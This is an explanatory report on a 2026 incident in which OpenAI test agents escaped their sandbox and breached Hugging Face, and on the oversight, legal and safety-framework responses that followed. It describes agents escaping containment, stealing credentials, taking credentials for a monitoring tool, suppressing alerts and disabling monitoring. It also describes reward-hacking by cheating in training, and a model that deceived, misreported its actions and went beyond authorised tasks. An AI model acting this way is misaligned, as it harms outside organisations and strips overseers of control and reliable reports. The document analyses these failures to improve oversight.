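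On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run and saw that these agents were also using a message board. Although the on-call staff knew which run was responsible, they advised that it did not need to stop, and the agents carried on. The advice may have seemed reasonable, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe computers and the alert concerned OpenAI's own network. It would have been harder to defend if the staff knew that agents had been observed reaching the internet in May, but it is unclear from OpenAI's account whether they did.

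Late on 4 July, the agents' activity disabled an internal software service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw they had identified. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again by 8 July.

This time, senior people were involved. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the response on 5 July, although the team in May and the responders in June had both seen agents using one. The leaders repaired a security flaw. If they had also known that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet for almost six weeks, they would have had reason to doubt that one repair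 was enough.

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Nobody at OpenAI knew, so it made no difference who had the authority to stop them. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. While investigating it on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had found the same credentials in its own investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

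After OpenAI decided to stop the agents, it took more than a week to finish doing so. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July it shut down another version that it had missed. Whoever orders a shutdown needs to know where every copy is running, and engineers have to build the tools to track this.

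### Poor containment or poor oversight

Some commentators treated the incident as a failure of containment. David Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity at Loughborough University, argued that developers need to be able to rely on containment much more than on a model's obedience. He is quoted in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026), an article for corporate governance professionals.

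There is good evidence for this reading. The agents found flaws that OpenAI had not known about, and OpenAI has since added separate layers of isolation so that the failure of one no longer lets an agent out. The test also gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

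Faults in training probably also contributed. In one training run, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program found a way to copy the original instead and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

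The other reading is that people failed to oversee the work. Governance Intelligence also quotes Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who argued that the fault lay in "a broader governance model" that relies on documents, fixed settings and occasional reviews. Wolfe-Pereira heads Alpha, an AI governance network, so he has an interest in persuading boards that they have a governance problem. The article appeared on 23 July, a month before OpenAI revealed the earlier warnings, and he offered no comparable evidence. The article also reports that OpenAI contained the problem before it affected production systems, which may be true of OpenAI's products but is wrong about Hugging Face's servers.

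Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said in the same article that people had chosen to switch off safeguards. OpenAI had a reason, since it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. But with safeguards off, containing the models depended much more on the isolation. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

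OpenAI's own chronology provides the best evidence of poor oversight. In May and on 27 June, staff noticed behaviour that could have justified stopping a run, and they did not need a better sandbox to notice it. The tests resumed on 7 July, although these observations had not reached the leaders handling the incident. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

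The agents got out because they were poorly contained, and poor oversight let them keep doing it from May to July. Engineers can't repair a flaw they don't know about, so any isolated environment has some chance of failing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve. That makes it more important to have someone who will stop a test at the first sign of escape.

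Such a person also depends on the monitoring, and between 8 and 13 July OpenAI's tools gave nobody a usable warning. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but an alert did reach staff on 27 June, and they investigated it correctly and let the run continue.

### OpenAI's plan of action

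OpenAI's plan, published on 26 August as part of the technical report, covers containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

To contain its models, OpenAI is cutting its research computers off from most of the internet. High-risk code from models must run in stronger sandboxes behind two independent layers of network isolation. The company is also developing tools that use its own models to attack the research environment regularly, to find flaws before an agent under test does.

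The monitoring software checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating or escape. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software flags something. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

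This rule would probably have changed the outcome if it had covered the alert of 27 June. The responders had traced the alert to real activity, so they could not have dismissed it as false and would have been expected to pause the run. Anyone who wanted the run to continue would then have had to argue for restarting it. The plan lists the rule under monitoring, but the rule settles a question of authority, which better software could not do.

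The alignment work tries to make the models less likely to misbehave. OpenAI is training them on the risks of unauthorised access and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in how it grades their work. It will also test models it uses only internally, because it did not intend to release the model that led the intrusion. During training, thresholds will determine whether misbehaviour calls for immediate containment, correction during the run or correction before the next one.

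For incident response, OpenAI will specify which behaviours staff must escalate and which teams must take part. It also promises to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart. This suggests those rights were not clear enough in June. The plan lists the decisions but doesn't name the people who will make them.

Most of the plan is technical, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI neglected governance. The company describes the report as an account of technical lessons and says it is separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. It also doesn't relabel the technical work as governance, since it calls a sandbox a security measure. OpenAI says the remedies went through its Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But both bodies are part of OpenAI,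 and the measures give no outsider the power to check or stop a run.

Another OpenAI agent escaped less than a month later. According to California's complaint, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agent left its sandbox during a training run on 20 September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is accurate, OpenAI had cut detection time from a week to minutes, but people still took far longer to act than the plan provides for.

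Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. During the incident, the agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the 27 June alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. California cites this discovery in its lawsuit, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The layers of isolation therefore have to protect the monitoring as well as the internet.

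### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI also let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they note.

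OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and arranged conversations with staff. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) says that the company asked them to examine only that week, but the investigators' own report gives the period as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the observation in May and the six days between the intrusion and the alert of 19 July. The investigators studied the agents rather than OpenAI's management, so the public account of who knew what still comes mainly from OpenAI.

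METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. They would have broad access and could run the models and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This would help them find out why a model misbehaved. To learn why a run continued after a warning, they would also need to see internal messages and interview the people who made the decisions.

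### Who paused training and who restarted it

OpenAI had already shown that it could stop work on a model. On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, it said it had paused a different pre-release model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

After the intrusion, OpenAI also delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. On 18 August it announced that it had paused this training for two weeks for models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After the escape of 20 September, it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

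OpenAI decided when to pause training and when to restart it. In August it resumed its largest run two days after publishing a plan in which several of the tools were still under development. In September it said it would resume training once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, which left OpenAI to judge whether it had met its own condition. It had no permit for training comparable to Cruise's permits for driverless cars. When California suspended those permits, Cruise needed the regulator's agreement to put its driverless cars back on the road.

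The pauses count in OpenAI's favour, because delays are expensive for a company whose rivals are also training new models. They are weaker evidence that the restarts were safe. The September escape came 23 days after the largest run resumed, but it may have happened in a different run, so it doesn't show that OpenAI restarted too early. To judge whether the restarts were safe, an outsider would need to know what OpenAI checked beforehand, what result would have led it to wait longer, and who signed the decision.

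### Harm from safety tests

Other developers' tests have also harmed outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. In July 2026 Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said in August that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

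Without these tests, a company might release a model that could attack thousands of organisations, and learn of the danger only from the victims. But a realistic test of a model's ability to do harm can cause damage, especially if the testers switch off the safeguards that would normally restrain the model.

Besides breaking into Hugging Face, the agents took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and stored files in a user's account on a third service. None of these parties had agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. Hugging Face had to investigate the intrusion and replace its stolen credentials. OpenAI had accepted a residual risk on behalf of organisations that did not know about the test and could not refuse.

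Developers can keep testing, but before they switch off any safeguards, they could show an independent reviewer how the isolation works and who will stop the run, much as they would in a safety case for a product. They could also agree in advance to compensate outsiders harmed by a test, who now have to rely on the developer's goodwill or go to court.

### Official inquiries and the California lawsuit

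Regulators had trouble finding rules that applied to a model still in development. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to secure them and report serious incidents. As The Next Web points out, these duties begin when a provider puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never did so with the research model that led the intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and was released later, which could complicate the argument that the duties did not apply. They would still not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

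American states have mostly used general laws on business conduct. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI and told it to preserve its documents. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says OpenAI "released" the model, which conflicts with the company's account. Whether the model was released matters little for a demand to keep documents, but under the EU's rules it determines whether the developer has any duty.

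In late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. His office is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also examining OpenAI and other developers.

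California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced. On 16 November he sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, claiming that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its work in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance.

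The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that it put growth and speed before safety. The first allegation is the easiest to support from OpenAI's own report. Staff had already seen agents reaching the internet, though nobody could have known in May that the agents would attack Hugging Face. The missed warnings don't prove the allegation about the company's priorities, because people in a careful organisation can also fail to pass on information. Internal messages about why the tests resumed on 7 July would be better evidence.

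The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and a company that carefully counts minor escapes will report more of them than one that doesn't look for them. But outsiders cannot judge how serious the undisclosed incidents were without the details. California accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

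OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had been open about the incident and would continue to work with Bonta's office. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he added that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is common, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI promised and did.

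In 2025, before the incident, Bonta signed a binding agreement that allowed OpenAI to restructure and required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The lawsuit might reveal whether that committee heard about the warnings in May and June.

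California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would pay a total of 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

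An injunction would matter more than a fine of that size, because a judge could order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests and penalise it if it disobeyed. The judge would need engineers to explain which changes would work and how to check them. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

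## AI developers' safety frameworks and safety cases

OpenAI did not need anyone's permission to train the models that broke into Hugging Face, so it relied mostly on rules it had written itself. Several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish such rules as safety frameworks. A framework states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Early frameworks also set conditions for halting development or release if safeguards were inadequate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

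### From a capability test to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three AI capabilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It concerns only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can, for example, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

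OpenAI's engineers begin with automated tests and decide beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. An attacker would try to get past the model's refusals, so the engineers test a version that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. They still treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better tools may later let the same model do more. If the scores are inconclusive, specialists can investigate further, for instance with laboratory studies.

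A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a report that covers the ways severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains.

The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule is less strict than it sounds because specifying a safeguard is easier than building one and OpenAI writes the standard itself. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

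OpenAI was late to update its framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI was only then announcing a rewrite of the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Some work on Astra continued in environments that met stricter security standards, but much of it waited for engineers to upgrade the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. In early September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical and began releasing it, reserving its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. This followed the halt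 rule only if OpenAI had specified good enough safeguards by then, which the framework leaves OpenAI to judge.

### Who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards, then recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. He or his designate also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", so he can decide without it.

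Only the board can reverse his decisions or require different ones. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

There is a case for putting one named person in charge. At Uber, nobody had the sole job of assessing the combined risk of the test cars, and when a committee holds a veto, each member can assume that another will use it. But Altman is also responsible for OpenAI's growth, and he or his designate chooses the advisers in the group. As with the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, the people who bear the residual risk have no part in the decision.

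### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices meet new legal requirements, chiefly California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how the company manages the most serious risks. Much of the new document repeats it, including the wording of the top cybersecurity tier, but the new document also makes several substantive changes.

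The newer framework applies to smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, whose threshold is thousands of casualties. It covers any single incident to which a model materially contributes and which causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. For example, it would cover an attack in which criminals used a model to shut down a hospital network and 80 patients died.

It also adds two kinds of risk. One is harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, and still prefers to handle such risks by monitoring a model after release. The other is loss of control, which has three provisional tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including by software that reads its written reasoning. In the third, monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that the model is evading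 human control. Testing for the third tier is difficult because a model that can deceive its monitors might also deceive its testers.

The most useful addition is that OpenAI must record in writing why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. For example, the justification might rely on monitors that read the model's reasoning, and a new training method might make that reasoning harder to read. If the company has written down that dependence, an employee who sees the change coming can point out that the old approval no longer holds.

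The remaining additions make OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU code, with the Irish company's board overseeing risk for EU purposes. They also require OpenAI to reassess the framework every year, publish material changes and the reasons for them within 30 days, and check whether it has to report an incident to the authorities.

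These duties partly justify the word "governance" in the title, though most of the document describes engineering. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for release decisions, which the chief executive still makes. It also sets no figure for acceptable risk.

### A worked safety case

A safety case goes further than a written justification because it links each claim to the evidence for it. Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a new model as a coding agent. The agent will work in a sandbox without internet access, and other software will watch for escapes. The developer's claim is that over the next year the agent is acceptably unlikely to escape without anyone noticing. It supports the claim with three smaller ones:

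| Smaller claim | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely tries to leave | 20 attempts in 200,000 trial tasks | 1 in 10,000 tasks |
| The sandbox stops nearly every attempt | 300 attempts by testers, none successful | at most about 1 in 100 succeeds |
| The monitor notices nearly every escape | 380 of 400 staged escapes caught | 1 in 20 missed |

The sandbox figure is a cautious estimate. If more than 1 in 100 attempts succeeded, 300 attempts would have had at least a 95% chance of producing a success.

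The argument connects the evidence to the main claim. An unnoticed escape requires the agent to try, the sandbox to fail and the monitor to miss it, so the developer multiplies the three rates:

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/20,000,000 per task

If staff give the agent 12 million tasks a year, the developer should expect up to 0.6 unnoticed escapes a year (12 million ÷ 20 million), or about one every 20 months.

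The multiplication assumes that the monitor's chance of missing an escape doesn't depend on how the agent got out. That could easily be wrong, because during the Hugging Face intrusion OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a monitoring tool. If every way out of the sandbox also disabled the monitor, the expected number would be 12 a year instead of 0.6. The test results in the table would be the same, so a reviewer could find this fault only by examining the argument.

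The evidence may also be flawed. The testers may be worse at escaping than the agent, or the agent may behave better when it recognises a test.

Suppose the reviewers are satisfied with the estimate of 0.6 unnoticed escapes a year, or one every 20 months. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, because the tests cannot show whether that rate is acceptable. Under OpenAI's framework, that person would be the chief executive or someone he designates.

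### The objection from safety engineers

British regulators formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and other industries followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their frameworks.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI safety cases leave out much of the traditional method. Traditionally, engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, and in effect treat a model as safe because its developer has tested it and found nothing wrong. In aerospace, an engine is safe to use because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and tests such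 as firing birds into it are only part of the safety case.

They also find faults in the reasoning. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. They therefore warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made.

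AI developers make many decisions that affect safety, even though nobody chooses the billions of numbers inside a language model one by one. Feakins and colleagues mention changing the training data or methods to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, and considering beforehand whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Developers still have to rely more on testing than engineers who choose the shape of a turbine blade and can calculate the stress on it, so a developer could argue that the comparison with engines is unfair.

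The Hugging Face intrusion supports the argument for starting safety cases before training. OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved, so a safety case written for release would not have existed. OpenAI had also rewarded cheating in one of its training runs, and a safety case begun before training could have recorded the problem and its possible effects on later models.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced its own safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's behaviour, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now thinks developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

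Feakins and colleagues criticise an earlier proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", so they would probably still worry about dividing the work into stages. The division does little harm if each review follows up on the problems found in the last one. If a review starts afresh, a team might approve a model for office use without learning that it was rewarded for cheating six months earlier.

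Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face agents, objects more basically that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk, and that he is describing badly made ones. But a company that wants to launch a product has a motive to make them badly. British nuclear operators have to satisfy an outside regulator, whose job includes finding flaws in their safety cases, whereas OpenAI's safety cases go to OpenAI itself.

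### Anthropic's pledge and OpenAI's shelved model

A company can rewrite a safety framework that it wrote for itself. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the reason in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

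The argument for such a condition is that if the most careful developer stops while the others continue, less careful companies will soon have the most capable models, and the pause may make nobody safer. OpenAI's framework has had a related clause since April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in this way only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

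Anthropic's condition would rarely apply, because it requires a company to be well ahead of all the others. At most one company can be, and none is when the leaders are close together. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would be obliged to pause in a tight race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. After Anthropic dropped its earlier pledge in February 2026, the company could no longer be held to that promise, though it did pause some of its riskier training later that year.

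On 28 September, OpenAI said that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because the model failed its internal safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe.

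The same model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted limits and letting it push through obstacles. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI would investigate the regression and keep working on the underlying model.

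OpenAI held back a launch, at least temporarily, because a model fell short of a standard that no law required the company to apply. A self-imposed rule can therefore bind the company that wrote it. The decision is weaker evidence that the published framework led OpenAI to hold the model back. Deception and overstepping are not among the framework's three tracked abilities, although it lists good behaviour on both as possible grounds for trusting a model. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders cannot apply that bar to the next model without knowing how OpenAI measures it. Waiting was also easier than it might have been, because GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks before, and a bad launch would have been unusually embarrassing just after another OpenAI agent had escaped from a training run.

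### Outside checks

OpenAI has compared AI safety to car safety, which improved through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Carmakers did not write the traffic laws or decide when to enforce them. Frontier developers face several outside checks, which differ in what they can compel developers to do, what they let outsiders see and what happens after a problem is found.

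| Check | Legal force | What outsiders can see | After a bad finding | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Agreement with the developer | Selected models, data and staff | A report, possibly redacted | OpenAI signed up four groups in November |
| White House Accord | None | Whatever the company's assessors may see | No legal penalty | Six companies signed in September |
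| California's transparency law | Statute | Published frameworks; incident reports to the state | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Statute | Documents and, if the Commission demands it, the model | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | Commission able to enforce since August |

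Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for weeks or months. On 12 September OpenAI's Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to give such evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will assess the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training.

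The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes all four but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat and may speak only to certain staff. Transluce may not tell the public about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo may publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

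The evaluators have deep enough access to find technical faults that OpenAI has missed. But, as thezvi points out, none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own framework. An evaluator in Apollo's position could discover that a model was deceptive without learning whether Altman had overruled the Safety Advisory Group to release it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They have a quarrel with the company, but the pledge they are comparing the agreements with is public.

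OpenAI says the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The accord may have given OpenAI a reason to sign up evaluators sooner, but it would give them no right to stay if OpenAI ended the arrangement.

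Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act the first law in the United States to regulate frontier developers. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and publish a report when they release a new model. The law doesn't set thresholds or specify which models are safe enough. A developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined, but only the attorney general can bring the case.

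This partly addresses the problem with Anthropic's pledge. A developer may still weaken its framework, but it has to publish the new version and its reasons, and it must follow the old one until it does. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague commitments, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to reduce risk "sufficiently". The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company deciding whether to delay a major model.

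In its November lawsuit under consumer-protection law, California claims that OpenAI assured the public that its tests were run under strict controls and constant oversight, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. If the state wins on that point, developers will have to treat their public statements about safety as promises a court may enforce, even where the transparency law doesn't apply.

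The EU has the strongest powers of the four. Besides the security and reporting duties, its rules require providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most of the detail comes from a code of practice, because harmonised standards for these duties don't exist yet. Under the code, OpenAI documents its risk assessment in a report for each covered model and considers every six months whether the reports for its most capable models need updating. The European Commission can demand documents and examine a model itself. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million, enough to affect a decision about a release. But the duties may not cover a model that its developer never puts on the market, such as the one that led the Hugging Face intrusion.

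Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028, and some members of Congress have proposed nationwide independent security audits for the most powerful models. New York's annual audits of hiring software often revealed little, and employers could keep using the software whatever the results. An auditor of a frontier developer would need to see the safety cases, the test results behind them and the record of who accepted the residual risk. A regulator would also need the power to make the company act on the auditor's findings.

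## Runtime controls presented as AI governance

Safety frameworks deal mainly with whether a company should release a model. After release, software called runtime controls can allow, block, delay or escalate an AI system's actions while the system operates. Since late 2025, Microsoft, Amazon and several researchers have used the word "governance" for runtime controls that check each action a model takes as an agent.

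### How vendors use the word

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced a free software package and described governance as "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away" (pip is a command that installs software). The package includes a policy engine, digital identities for agents, a kill switch and automatic grading of compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act. In May, Microsoft (2026) divided the work on agents between two of its products, one to "build and orchestrate" them and the other to "govern and audit" them.

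Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells similar controls. Its documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, describes them as "policy-based governance of agent interactions", and the trade publication AWSInsider adopted the word "governance" in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability* (2026). Some academics use the word in the same way. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) includes a table on how AI is changing software development, and its entry for governance is "Continuous V&V, monitoring, and control" (V&V is verification and validation).

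Microsoft's announcement also uses "governance" in its older sense, which concerns who makes the decisions. The company hopes to hand the toolkit to a foundation so that the wider community can govern it, because agent governance is "too important to be controlled by any single vendor".

### How a policy engine works

Suppose the online shop's refund agent now works in dollars, under a rule that any refund above $200 needs a manager's approval. A customer complains about a broken coffee machine, and the agent decides to refund $240. It cannot pay the money itself, so it sends a gateway a request that names the refund tool, the order and the amount. The policy engine compares the request with the shop's rules. If the amount were $200 or less, the gateway would pass the request to the payment service. Because the amount is higher, the gateway holds the request and notifies the support manager,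 who approves or refuses it. The engine records the request, the rule it applied and the result.

The engine checks the amount, not the conversation, and always gives the same answer to the same request under the same rule. Microsoft claims its engine completes 99% of checks in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds quality evaluations and policy controls*, published by AWS in December 2025, includes a sample rule much like this one, which lets a user with the role "refund-agent" process refunds below $200. The sample has no approval step, so it refuses a request for $240. The shop could add one with what AWS calls a temporal policy, which takes earlier events into account. Such a policy can require an approval before a payment or keep a running total under a budget. Without a running total, an agent could pay $240 as two refunds of $120. But AWS limits these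 policies to a single session, so a customer who came back the next day might start with a new total unless the shop kept its own count.

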